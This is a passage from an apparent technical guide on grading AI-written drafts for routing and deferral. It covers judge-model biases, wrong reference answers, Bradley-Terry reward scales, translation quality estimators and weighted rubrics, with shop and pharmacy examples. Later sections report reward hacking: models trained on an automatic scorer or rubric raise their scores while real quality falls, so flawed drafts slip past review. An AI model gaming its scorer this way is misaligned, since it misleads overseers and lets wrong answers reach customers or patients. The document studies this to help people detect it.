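Garg and Sagtani also used the judge's scores to train three routers. The correct label for each query was the cheapest model that had scored a 2. On the Alpaca queries used for training and testing, this was the smallest model 79.3% of the time. All three routers learned to choose it for nearly every query, and their accuracy was 79.3% to 79.4%, no better than always using the smallest model. Replacing the information about each query with random numbers made no difference.

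Accuracy on labels is the wrong target for a router, because a needless call to a large model wastes a little money, while a missed call can leave the customer with a wrong answer. A router trained for accuracy should choose the most likely label, which is always the most common one when it lacks good evidence about a particular query. On the test queries, one router missed 621 needed calls and made one needless call.

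When the researchers gave all four labels equal weight in training, the router did choose other models, which they take as evidence that the task is learnable. But averaged over the four labels, it chose the right model only 31% of the time, against 25% for random guessing, so the features they gave it (such as length and punctuation) were probably very weak indicators of difficulty.

The study attributes part of the routers' failure to the judge's errors, but its experiments do not establish this. The routers were trained only on Alpaca, which has no official answers, so nobody knows how many of the labels were wrong. The study also reports an "opportunity cost" of 13 to 17 points, which none of its routers recovered and which comes mainly from the two graders' disagreement about the gain on MMLU.

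The judge had the same weights as the second-largest Gemma model, so it graded its own answers along with the other models', and any preference for its own style is mixed in with the other effects. Exact match is also imperfect because it credits guesses and ignores explanations, and the researchers could use it only on multiple-choice questions. They relied on the judge alone for the programming tasks, although running the code would have been a better test. There is still a strong case for checking a judge by model and by subject, because the disagreements on MMLU and MedQA are far too large to be noise.

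### Length, style and position

Other researchers have isolated judges' biases by changing one feature of an answer while trying to keep its quality the same. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, showed 18 judges pairs of answers, one better than the other. They counted how many of each judge's correct verdicts became wrong after a change, which separates bias from lack of knowledge. When they made the worse answer longer, 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts became wrong, as did 31% of o4-mini's and 66% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Claude and o4-mini had been about 89% accurate on the original pairs, so a judge's accuracy on ordinary examples is a poor guide to this bias. When the worse answer was given attractive formatting, the figures for the same three judges were 22%, 14% and 41%.

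The newest judges have partly different biases from older ones. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, and subtracted the changes that occur when the same prompt is sent twice. Swapping the order of the answers changed 37% and 21% of verdicts for the 2024 judges, but at most 6% for the 2026 ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, whereas all five 2026 judges marked them down, even when the padded answer was better.

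Emotional tone affected the 2026 judges at least as much as the older ones. The effect was even clearer in some much cheaper judges that return only a probability for each option. A typical one fell from 99% to 42% accuracy when the better answer was rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. The rewrites may also have made the answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop.

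Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found much more inconsistency. Swapping the order of the answers changed the verdicts of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. Their difficult cases compared answers from a single model, which were close in quality. They also allowed ties and did not subtract random variation, which probably explains much of the difference from Lukassen and colleagues' figures. People did worse, giving inconsistent verdicts on about a third of complex comparisons.

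These figures all come from comparisons between two answers and may not carry over to a judge that grades one answer at a time. Answer order cannot bias such a judge, and anyone who does compare pairs can run each comparison in both orders. Bias from length and tone is harder to deal with because length and tone vary from model to model. If the larger model writes longer or warmer replies, the judge's bias will change the estimated gain from deferring. The same may happen when a judge compares a model's drafts with replies written by staff.

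### When the reference is wrong

In *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), world experts supplied the reference solutions, but some were still wrong. The researchers gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. They avoided judge models by turning formulas into numbers. For example, a problem about how fast a particle converts to light came with a mass, a speed and a refractive index to put into the result. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50. The researchers had first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they checked with the experts, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions, and the agent's answer was right in each case. Two prompts had also left a convention open, so the answer key had to allow for more than one choice.

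Published benchmarks have the same problem. Across the six physics benchmarks that Ansari and colleagues audited, reviewers attributed 194 of 308 errors to a flawed question or reference, 95 to the grader and only 19 to the model. After they repaired 29 of the 50 questions on one benchmark and dropped another, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grader. On four of the six benchmarks, though, they reviewed only questions that the model had apparently failed, so they would have missed any wrong answer that matched a wrong reference.

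A judge model often repeats mistakes in the reference answer. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), judges given a deliberately false solution gave some correct student answers almost no marks. They still ranked the answers in roughly the right order, but that doesn't help when each answer must be marked right or wrong. Newer judges that follow references more faithfully could be more vulnerable to wrong references.

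Wrong references can also favour the people who wrote them. Suppose experts are right 95% of the time, a model is right 98% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the experts' own answers serve as references, the experts score 100% and the model scores about 93% (0.95 × 0.98). With a deferral cost of 0.05, the experts still score higher, so the system sends every query to them. But their true accuracy minus the cost is 90%, below the model's 98%.

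### Building a grader for the shop

The shop should first write down what counts as a pass. "Staff could send this reply unchanged, and nothing in it contradicts our policy" is easier to apply than "good". The criterion also has to cover borderline cases such as replies that are correct but vague. A reply that stops mid-sentence is a failure if customers would receive it that way. If it was cut off by a length limit that applies only in the test, the shop should raise the limit and run the test again. Unless the shop uses graded scores, it also has to decide whether partly good replies pass.

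Some emails have a short, fixed answer, such as a price or a delivery date. For these, the shop can try exact match first and call the judge only when the match fails. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) grades search questions this way. When Huang, Zeng and colleagues used the same order for mathematics, the graders accepted about 3 percentage points more of the right answers than rules alone did, and over 98% of the answers they accepted were right.

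For other emails, the judge's prompt should contain the customer's message, the reply, the relevant policy and the criterion. The judge should come from a different model family than any model it grades. Small changes to the prompt can change many of the judge's labels. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (Li, 2026) used a judge model to recheck 114 cases that two small decision models had both apparently got wrong, and changing the judge's instruction from "strict" to "lenient" flipped 28% of its labels. A judge told to ignore length may still react to padding, as the 2026 judges did with Lukassen and colleagues' prompt.

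Next, two members of staff should grade a few hundred replies without knowing which model wrote them, and settle their disagreements. This gold subset should include replies the judge passed and replies it failed. It should also include a few empty or garbled replies, because Huang, Zeng and colleagues found that these can fool judge models. The shop should count false passes and false fails separately, because an overall agreement rate doesn't show which kind of mistake the judge makes. In *Beyond Case Law*, the judge agreed with people 88% of the time, and nearly all of its mistakes were false fails.

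The shop should then break these counts down by model and by topic. For the largest Gemma model, an average over MMLU and MedQA would have shown the judge to be about 9 points too strict and hidden that it was too lenient on medicine. Each group needs a fair number of replies, because with 100 right answers, a false-fail rate of 10% is uncertain by about 6 points either way. Someone should also read the disagreements, because the judge, the reference or the staff member may be wrong.

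If the judge's error rates still differ between models after these repairs, the shop can correct the pass rates with a formula or have people grade that topic. Equal error rates do less harm, but they still shrink the measured gain. If the judge fails 15% of both models' right answers and passes 3% of their wrong ones, a true gain of 20 points is measured as about 16. If calling the larger model costs the equivalent of 18 points, the shop will keep those emails with the small model when it should pass them on.

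## Score answers with reward models and quality estimators

A reward model gives each answer a numerical score, so it can distinguish a barely acceptable reply from an excellent one, which a pass-or-fail grade treats as equal. It needs no reference answer and usually costs much less to run than a strong judge model. The usual training method leaves part of the scale undefined, so anyone using the score in a deferral rule should first know what it measures.

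### How preferences become a number

Developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a language model to give each answer a number, called its reward, so that the answers people preferred tend to get higher rewards. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, dates from 1952. For a prompt x and answers A and B, with rewards r(x, A) and r(x, B), it is

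P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

For each pair, the training loss is −log σ(reward of the preferred answer − reward of the rejected one). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

Suppose two replies to the blender email have rewards of 2.3 and 1.2. The gap is 1.1, and σ(1.1) is 0.75, so the model predicts that people will choose the first reply 75% of the time. The loss is 0.29 if a person chooses the first reply and 1.39 if they choose the second, in which case training narrows the gap.

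| Reward gap | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 62% |
| 1.10 | 75% |
| 2.20 | 90% |
| 4.60 | 99% |

### A scale with no fixed zero

Now add a constant k(x) to the reward of every answer to prompt x. The constant may be different for each prompt, as long as it is the same for all answers to one prompt. Then

σ([r(x, A) + k(x)] − [r(x, B) + k(x)]) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Every predicted preference and the training loss stay the same, so no amount of this kind of preference data can determine k(x). In theory, reward differences are therefore meaningful only between answers to the same prompt.

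This is a problem for the simplest deferral rule, which defers every draft whose reward is below a cut-off. In the invented example below, two reward models fit people's choices equally well. The second adds 2.0 to all rewards for the jug email and subtracts 1.0 from all rewards for an email about a delivery date.

| | Jug: small model | Jug: larger model | Delivery: small model | Delivery: larger model | Deferred at a cut-off of 1.0 |
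|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | Jug |
| Second reward model | 2.4 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Delivery |

In both rows, the larger model's advantage is 1.1 on the jug email and 0.1 on the delivery email, so a rule based on this advantage would lead to the same choice with either reward model.

Rewards vary a lot between prompts. In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) studied when a system should stop sampling drafts from a model and use the best one so far. They found large differences in median reward across 100 prompts, even with one language model and one reward model, so they rejected a fixed cut-off. Their method estimates, for each prompt, the reward that only 1% of the model's drafts would exceed, and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to compare each draft with that benchmark. The system earned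 the same reward as one that always samples a fixed number of drafts, with 15–35% fewer drafts on average.

Although the benchmark removes k(x), it comes from the model's own answers. If all the model's drafts about a warranty are wrong, the best of them will still score well against the benchmark. A shop can use the method to decide when more drafts from the same model are no longer worth the cost, but not when to ask someone else.

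### From a reward gap to money

A win rate measures how consistently people prefer one answer to another, which can differ greatly from how much better that answer is. Nearly everyone might prefer a reply without a typo to the same reply with one, giving a gap of 4.60 or more, though the typo costs the shop almost nothing. A friendly reply that promises a refund the shop doesn't offer could cost $20, yet it might lose to a correct but curt reply only 75% of the time, a gap of 1.10.

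*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) estimates the strength of preferences from other data, such as how quickly people choose, since quick choices often indicate strong preferences. In tests with simulated people, the method matched standard Bradley-Terry training with 61–83% of the data. But even under favourable assumptions, such data determine utility only up to a linear transformation, so somebody still has to set the zero and decide how many dollars one unit is worth.

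A gap also doesn't show whether either answer is acceptable. Lai, Hu and Ye (2026), in *RouteJudge*, built a platform where people compare answers from models that different routers chose, without knowing which model wrote which. People can choose either side, a tie, or "Both Bad", which gives both sides a score of zero. The Bradley-Terry formula has no equivalent label. If the small and the larger model make the same mistake about a warranty, their gap will be close to zero, and a rule based only on the gap will send the small model's draft when the email should have gone to a member of staff.

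*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore recommends a calibration step that converts rewards into probabilities before a router uses them. The shop can calibrate with its gold subset. Suppose staff have graded several hundred drafts about damaged goods, and 60% of the drafts with rewards between 0 and 1 passed, compared with 85% of those with rewards between 1 and 2. In the shop's take-over example, staff should write the reply when a draft has less than a 75% chance of being good, so the first group should go to staff and the second to customers.

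The probability can then go into V·P − L·(1 − P), which is in dollars. The shop should check the calibration separately for each topic, since k(x) may vary between them, and check it again whenever the reward model changes. A new version could predict preferences with the same accuracy but have different constants.

### Predicting the reward before a model answers

To use rewards, a router has to predict the reward each model would get. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this is possible. The researchers used 4,000 prompts, 1,000 each from general chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding. Five open-weight models, two Llama and three Gemma, each wrote 32 answers to every prompt. Three small reward models, all trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, scored the answers, and the researchers averaged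 the scores over the 32 answers.

They then converted each prompt into 1,024 numbers with a standard text-embedding model and, for each language model, fitted a linear formula that predicts the average reward from those numbers. They used half of the prompts for fitting and the other half for testing. The table shows R², the share of the variation between prompts that the predictions explain, as a range over the five language models. An R² of zero means the predictions are no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means they are worse.

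| Reward model | All test prompts | Within single categories |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 0.46 to 0.59 | 0.19 to 0.50 |
| GRM-2B | 0.29 to 0.45 | −0.21 to 0.61 |
| InternLM | 0.22 to 0.44 | −0.14 to 0.36 |

The researchers call this remarkable precision, which seems generous. Even the best overall figure leaves about 40% of the variation unexplained, and some of the predictions within mathematics and instruction following are useless. Still, it is surprising that a linear formula works at all, because the average reward includes k(x), and under the theory k(x) could be completely unpredictable.

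Hasanaliyev and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call speculative. Developers usually make a reward model by further training a language model on many prompts with only a few answers each, and one scale for all prompts may be easier for a network to learn than a separate scale for each. Some answers, such as refusals, may also get low rewards whatever the prompt, which would tie the scales of different prompts together. Both explanations are plausible. The training loss doesn't determine k(x), but the network still has to output some number, and that number will probably be similar for similar prompts.

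A high R² in predicting rewards is weak evidence that a predictor will route well, because routing depends on differences between models on the same prompt. If a reward model gave all coding answers low rewards, for example, a predictor could learn this and reach a high R² without learning anything about which model codes better.

Those differences are more reliable than the individual predictions. If the researchers fit all the linear formulas on the same prompts with the same settings, subtracting one formula from another gives exactly the formula they would get by fitting the difference in rewards directly, so any k(x) cancels, even if it is pure noise.

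In the routing test, the system chose the model with the highest predicted reward minus λ times a cost proportional to the model's number of parameters. Dekoninck and colleagues' rule makes the same trade-off. A constant k(x) doesn't affect the choice, because it shifts every model's value equally for a given prompt. But using one λ for every prompt assumes that a unit of reward is worth the same for a poem as for a tax question, and nothing in the training data supports that assumption.

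For each prompt, the researchers measured how far the chosen model's average reward fell short of the best model's. Across the range of λ, their router gave a better trade-off between this shortfall and cost than using any single model, choosing at random, or shuffling the router's choices among the prompts. Shuffling doesn't change how often each model is called, so the router's improvement over it must come from matching models to prompts. With two of the three reward models, the router also beat a rule that was given each prompt's category and used the best model for it. With the third, that rule did slightly better at one point. Zooter, a more complicated router that predicts which model will win, did about as well.

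The same reward model that trained the router also scored it, so these results don't show that people would like the chosen answers better. A second test avoided this problem by using 12,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The method again beat the simpler baselines, as well as Zooter, and nearly matched the rule that knew each question's subject. That is a good result for such a simple method, but it also suggests that an organization whose questions fall into well-defined topics could get most of the benefit from a table of average scores by topic. Similarly, in *LLMRouterBench*, a larger comparison described in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), several sophisticated routers did not consistently beat simple baselines.

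### Deferring the worst translations

A cascade can score the draft itself. Translation is a good place to test this because researchers have used years of human ratings to train quality estimators, which score a translation against its source text without a reference translation. Unlike Bradley-Terry training, training on absolute ratings gives the scores a somewhat consistent scale across different texts.

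Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Smart, not Hard*, built a cascade from two versions of the translation model Tower-v2, with 7 and 70 billion parameters. The small version translates a batch of texts, the quality estimator CometKiwi scores the translations, and the texts with the lowest scores go to the large version. The researchers thought a fixed score cut-off would be too hard to set, so they fixed the share of texts to defer instead. Choosing the lowest-scoring share still compares scores across texts, so the method would be riskier with a Bradley-Terry reward model, where k(x) could determine which texts score lowest.

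They tested the cascade on 11 language pairs from WMT24, the 2024 edition of an annual machine translation competition. The large model was better on average for every pair, but according to MetricX, an automatic metric, it beat the small model on only 43% of individual texts and tied or lost on the rest. By the same metric, the cascade matched the large model's average quality while calling it for 50–60% of texts. Choosing which texts to send to the large model by their length, or by the probability the small model assigned to its own translation, worked about as well as choosing at random.

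Two professional translators, one for English to Spanish and one for English to Japanese, then rated both models' translations of 500 texts. They rated the cascade not significantly different from the large model when it deferred 30–50% of texts. This doesn't establish equal quality, because a test with 500 texts and a strict significance threshold (p = 0.01) could easily miss a small loss. For the same reason, the human ratings don't show that the automatic metric was too pessimistic. They are still the best evidence in the study that the method works, and they put the cascade significantly above the small model alone at the same settings.

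Computation falls by a smaller percentage than calls to the large model do, because the small model and the estimator run on every text. With the smaller CometKiwi, which has 0.5 billion parameters, running both takes about 7.5/70 = 11% of the large model's computation. Deferring half of the texts therefore uses 61% of the computation needed to run the large model on all of them. With the 10.5-billion-parameter CometKiwi, it uses 75%.

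When Farinhas and colleagues used the human ratings to pick the best texts to defer, translation quality was much higher than with any estimator. Part of the shortfall must come from the estimators' mistakes, but part may come from scoring only the small model's translation.

### Low quality or a large gap

The decision to defer should depend on the gap between the two models' scores. A low score for the smaller model's answer is not enough reason to defer, because the larger model may do no better, as with the foreign-language emails in the classification example.

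In *Hybrid LLM*, Ding, Mallick and colleagues (2024) trained an early router for language models on the quality gap between a small and a large model. They defined an easy query as one where the small model's answer is about as good as the large model's, even if both answers are poor. The router takes only the query as input and predicts the probability that the small model's answer will score at least as high as the large model's. For training, they had each model answer 10,000 queries ten times, because a model's answers to the same query vary in quality. They scored the answers with BART score, an automatic measure of text quality that takes little compute.

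When the small model is much weaker, this probability is almost always near zero, and the router has little to learn from. For one such pair of models, it was zero for almost 90% of queries. The researchers therefore counted the small model as good enough if its score was within some margin t of the large model's, and chose the t that spread the training labels out most. That helps the router learn, but a shop should base t on its costs, setting it to the loss of quality it would accept for the cheaper answer.

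The results depended heavily on the pair of models. With their best router, sending 40% of queries to the smaller model lowered the average BART score by 0.0% for Llama 2 7B and 13B, 2.9% for Llama 2 13B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 10.3% for FLAN-T5 800M and the much larger Llama 2 13B. BEST-Route, a 2025 successor, also decides how many drafts to sample and scores them with a reward model. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) lists costs up to 60% lower for a 0.80% lower reward.

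Percentages like these are hard to interpret because adding a constant to every score changes them without changing how the answers compare. A drop from 2.0 to 1.9 is 5%, but after adding 8 to every score, the same drop is from 10.0 to 9.9, or 1%.

The gap also depends on the metric. Ding and colleagues rescored the answers with GPT-4 and compared the resulting gaps with those from BART score. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.46, depending on the pair of models. At 0.46, the router still worked fairly well when judged by GPT-4 score, which dropped by at most 2.1% when 40% of queries went to the small model. The router's advantage shrank as the correlation fell. Ding and colleagues suggest checking how well a score like BART score correlates with a small sample of human ratings before training on it, which seems wise.

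### Marking with the scorer that made the decision

Farinhas and colleagues used CometKiwi to decide which translations to defer, but they measured the results with MetricX and human translators. An invented example shows why. Suppose the small model translates two texts, both with a true quality of 70. The estimator is right on average but scores one at 80 and the other at 60. The cascade keeps the first and sends the second text to a large model, whose translation has a true quality of 75 and an estimated score of 75. The cascade's average quality is then 77.5 according to the estimator, but its true average is 72.5.

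| | Estimator's average | True average |
|---|---|---|
| Large model for both texts | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Cascade | 77.5 | 72.5 |

The estimator rates the cascade above the large model, but the cascade is actually worse. The deferral rule keeps drafts that score high, and some score high only because the estimator is wrong. If the same estimator is also used to evaluate the cascade, these errors are counted as good quality.

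*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls this metric interference. In one experiment, Tower-v2 7B wrote 20 translations of each text from English into Chinese, and the automatic metric COMET picked one. The average COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4. Without interference, a rise of that size would mean people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time. But BLEU, which counts words and phrases shared with a reference translation, fell from 44.5 to 40.2. BLEU is a crude measure, and other studies have found that people prefer translations chosen in this way, so the improvement may be real but smaller than the COMET scores suggest. Judge models had the same problem. When the judge Prometheus 2 chose the translations, its own scores rose while all the translation metrics fell.

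Evaluating translations with a different metric from the one that chose them helps only partly. Pombal and colleagues found that choosing translations with BLEURT, another neural metric, also distorted COMET scores, though less. Neural metrics tend to share training data and designs, so they tend to make the same mistakes. This applies to CometKiwi and MetricX too, which is why Farinhas and colleagues added human ratings.

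The distortion can be larger when developers train a model to score well on a metric, because the model can learn whatever the metric wrongly rewards. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report an example in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system trained with two automatic scorers as its reward, came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but human raters ranked it clearly lower for many of those pairs. For English to Japanese, human raters gave it 79.9 out of 100, behind at least six other systems, the best of which scored 85.8.

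In English to Egyptian Arabic, Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best automatic rank but a human score of 3.2, while GPT-4.1 scored 77.0. Like many other systems, it wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, and quality estimators usually have no information about which variety the customer asked for. Because the mistake was common, optimisation was probably not the only cause. Shy-hunyuan-MT did well in English to Chinese, where it was within 0.2 points of the best human score, but the automatic rankings were a poor guide to which language pairs it translated well.

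A deferral system can have the same problem. If the shop fine-tunes its small model to score higher with the reward model that decides which drafts to defer, more drafts will pass and fewer emails will reach staff. The dashboard will then show better quality at a lower cost, even if the replies haven't improved. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, reduce this risk by sending the comparisons on which a reward model is uncertain to a strong judge model. This worked significantly better than sending the same number at random. However, it misses the errors that the reward model makes with high confidence, which a fine-tuned model is most likely to exploit.

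The shop should therefore have staff grade a random sample of the drafts the rule let through, without seeing their scores. Staff already read the emails the rule defers, but an overrated draft goes straight to the customer, and nobody at the shop will see it unless it is in that sample or the customer complains.

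## Decide on partial credit and on how bad each failure is

To give partial credit to the draft that promises the jug but leaves out the postage, the shop can replace P in the utility formula with a score s between 0 and 1:

value of the reply = V·s − L·(1 − s)

With V and L at $10, a reply that scores 0.70 is worth $4. Under the formula, every tenth of a point is worth $2, whichever part of the reply it comes from. Whether that is reasonable depends on how the shop builds the score.

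### Word overlap and rating scales

The cheapest graded scores count the words that an answer shares with a reference. A common one is F1:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

ROUGE is a family of such measures for summaries, and ROUGE-1 counts single words. Suppose the reference is "We will send you a new jug today". The reply "We will not send you a new jug today" contains all eight of the reference's words and gets an F1 of 0.94. "A replacement is on its way" shares only "a" and gets 0.14. A deferral rule based on this score would send the refusal and defer the correct reply. Word overlap is a poor basis for decisions about single emails, though it may be useful for comparing systems over thousands of summaries.

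A rating scale needs defined levels for a person or a judge model to choose from. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) uses five levels for each criterion, from 0 for absent to 4 for fully present, and multiplies each rating by the criterion's weight. An answer rated 4 on a criterion with weight 10 and 2 on a criterion with weight 5 earns 50 of 60 possible units, or 0.83.

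A judge model's scores can differ from human graders' scores when it has no definitions for the specific question. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Morjaria and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4 marked medical students' answers about 0.4 points higher than human graders did on a 5-point scale. The difference disappeared when the model had a rubric for the question.

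Finer scales also tend to lower agreement. Deng, Farber and Tang (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, found that a model's marks for short science answers matched experts' marks well with two grades, but less well as the number of grades rose. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), two groups of teaching assistants agreed on the quality of 87% of solutions, but a model agreed with the graduate assistants on only 67%. The model often found the same mistakes as the assistants but rated them major when the assistants rated them minor.

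### How HealthBench turns points into a score

A weighted rubric replaces one vague rating with many narrow questions. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a well-known example. According to Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, it has about 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians wrote a separate rubric for each one. Every criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things an answer should not do. A judge model checks each criterion separately, and then

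score = points of all criteria met, including negative ones / total of the positive points

Suppose the shop's rubric gives 5 points for the jug, 3 for the postage and 2 for the delivery date, and the shop adds a criterion worth −8 for promising something its policy doesn't allow. A draft that covers the jug and the postage but also offers an unauthorised refund gets (5 + 3 − 8)/10 = 0. Without the refund it would get 0.80. If the rubric had 40 positive points instead of 10, the same refund would lower the score by only 0.20, so the effective penalty depends on how much else the rubric's author happened to list.

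OpenAI used macro-F1 to compare its grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians. Macro-F1 applies the F1 formula to verdicts instead of words. The F1 for "met" is twice the number of cases that both the grader and the physician marked "met", divided by the grader's "met" total plus the physician's "met" total. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for "not met". *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1, about as good as physicians' agreement with each other. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would get about 0.44.

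Physicians split on 22.5% of the cases, mostly borderline ones. Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing a few harsh graders would hardly help. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of a split, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. The shop could try showing its graders the customer's order history, though Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation.

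Newer graders do about as well or slightly better. In *MeditronFO* (2026), the open-weight model Gemma-4-31B reached 0.698 on the same data, compared with 0.672 for physicians against each other. Random variation between runs is also only a minor problem. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria over eight runs on a different benchmark.

The physician comparison covers only 34 general criteria, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. It leaves out the criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations, and Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on those. Because the difference between the two graders varies with the type of criterion, *MeditronFO* warns that no single constant can correct for it. A shop should therefore use one grader for all the answers it compares.

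People can agree much better than they did on HealthBench. For *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung et al., 2025), experts wrote rubrics for long reports in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Agreement between experts on whether a report met a criterion was 0.912, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The criteria tend to be concrete, such as whether a report states that breaching a liquidity policy could hurt a credit rating. Reviewers sent 41.4% of the criteria back for improvement at some stage, which probably raised agreement, though the tasks also differ from HealthBench's in many ways.

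### Four ways to combine criteria

A weighted average lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another, so the weights can decide who appears to write better. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers marked 24 model essays and six student essays in Korean, and the models led by 18.35 points out of 100, largely because of formal features and organisation. The students had the highest or joint highest averages for creativity and natural phrasing, so a rubric with more points for these would have narrowed the gap.

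*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how far minor additions can compensate for a major omission in a weighted sum. The researchers edited a small model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scored them this way. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the score by 0.9 points, which was no more than the score changed when they reworded the answer. Naming an extra item without discussing it added 7.3 points. After they trained the model on this score, its HealthBench result rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its result on separate physician-written criteria for getting the main decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote over 10,000 characters and failed both of the physician-written criteria for that case.

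Reweighting the rubric didn't help, with a result of 25.3. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) likewise found no consistent gain from different weights or from averaging in a hierarchy once the criteria were fixed. But giving credit for a group of criteria only if the answer met all of them raised the result from 26.0 to 34.9 without changing the wording of the criteria, though this was still far below the untrained model.

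If an answer fails a required item, its whole score is set to zero. Required items should be few, because each one gives the judge another chance to fail a good answer by mistake. If a judge is right 95% of the time on each criterion and its errors are independent, a flawless answer passes all three of three required items 86% of the time, but all ten of ten only 60% of the time. Many good drafts would then go to staff unnecessarily.

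A usability threshold, or pass mark, gives full value to every answer that scores at or above it and no value to the rest. This suits a shop that only wants to know whether it can send a reply.

The last option is a separate penalty for harmful content, applied outside the average. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, adding a needless high-risk medical test to an answer did not lower its weighted-sum score, because no criterion forbade it. The paper's method adds a clause to each group that cancels the group's credit if the answer does something specific and harmful, such as delaying urgent care. With these clauses, adding the test lowered the score by 5.8 points. Cancelling credit still can't take the score below zero, so a dangerous answer can score no lower than an empty one unless there is a separate penalty.

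### Nine criteria out of ten

Suppose a pharmacy's model answers a parent who asks how much paracetamol to give a feverish child. The rubric has ten criteria worth one point each, one of which is the correct dose. One draft gets the dose wrong but meets the other nine criteria. A second draft gets the dose right but misses two minor criteria, how to store the bottle and how long a fever usually lasts. A pharmacist's answer would meet all ten, and deferring to the pharmacist subtracts 0.15 on the same scale.

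| Rule | Wrong dose | Two minor omissions | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.9 | 0.8 | Minor omissions only |
| Dose required | 0 | 0.8 | Both |
| Pass mark of 0.75 | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Dose required, then pass mark of 0.75 | 0 | 1 | Wrong dose only |
| Average, minus 10 for a harmful dose | −9.1 | 0.8 | Both |

If answers are scored by averaging the criteria, the system sends the wrong dose to the parent and uses the pharmacist's time on storage advice. Averaging reduces the gap between the model's score and the pharmacist's on the dosing question to 0.1, the weight of a single criterion, and a fault can't justify deferral if its weight is below the penalty for deferring. If an answer must have the correct dose to get any credit, the gap grows to 1.

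The system can only estimate the chance p that the dose is wrong. If everything else in the draft is right, the expected gain from deferring is 0.1p under the average, p if the dose is required, and 10.1p with the penalty. Suppose deferring is worthwhile only when it gains more than 0.15. Then the system never defers because of the dose under the average, but it defers when p is above 15% if the dose is required, and when p is above 1.5% with the penalty. The size of the penalty therefore matters a great deal. One starting point for setting it is severity ratings, such as those experts gave to failures on OpenAI's GDPval benchmark of professional tasks.

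Under a pass mark, a change in score affects the decision only if it crosses the cut, however small or large the change is. With a cut at 0.75, a pharmacist who improves an answer from 0.76 to 1 adds nothing, but one who improves it from 0.74 to 0.76 adds the full value. One wrong verdict can also move a reply from 0.8 to 0.7, which, with the shop's values, changes its estimated worth by $20 under the pass mark and by $2 under the average. Since graders disagree most about borderline answers, a shop that uses a pass mark should check scores near it more carefully.

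These rules don't help if no criterion covers the fault. Farrow and colleagues took answers that OpenAI's o3 gave to 500 HealthBench questions and had a second model insert one medical error at a time, leaving the rest almost unchanged. Across 1,921 pairs, the original scored higher on the rubric 31% of the time, the two versions tied 58% of the time, and the version with the error scored higher 11% of the time. For dosage errors, 68.5% of pairs tied. Yet when two clinicians reviewed each of nine dosage errors, both said in every case that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

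The errors were planted, and nobody had checked the original answers for mistakes, so the figures don't show how often the rubric misses a wrong dose in real answers. They do show that a high rubric score is weak evidence of safety. Farrow and colleagues also tried checking each claim in an answer against search results. In tied pairs, this caught most of the planted errors, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. A pharmacy that deferred every flagged answer would send over half of its ordinary drafts to the pharmacist.

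### Is half an answer worth half?

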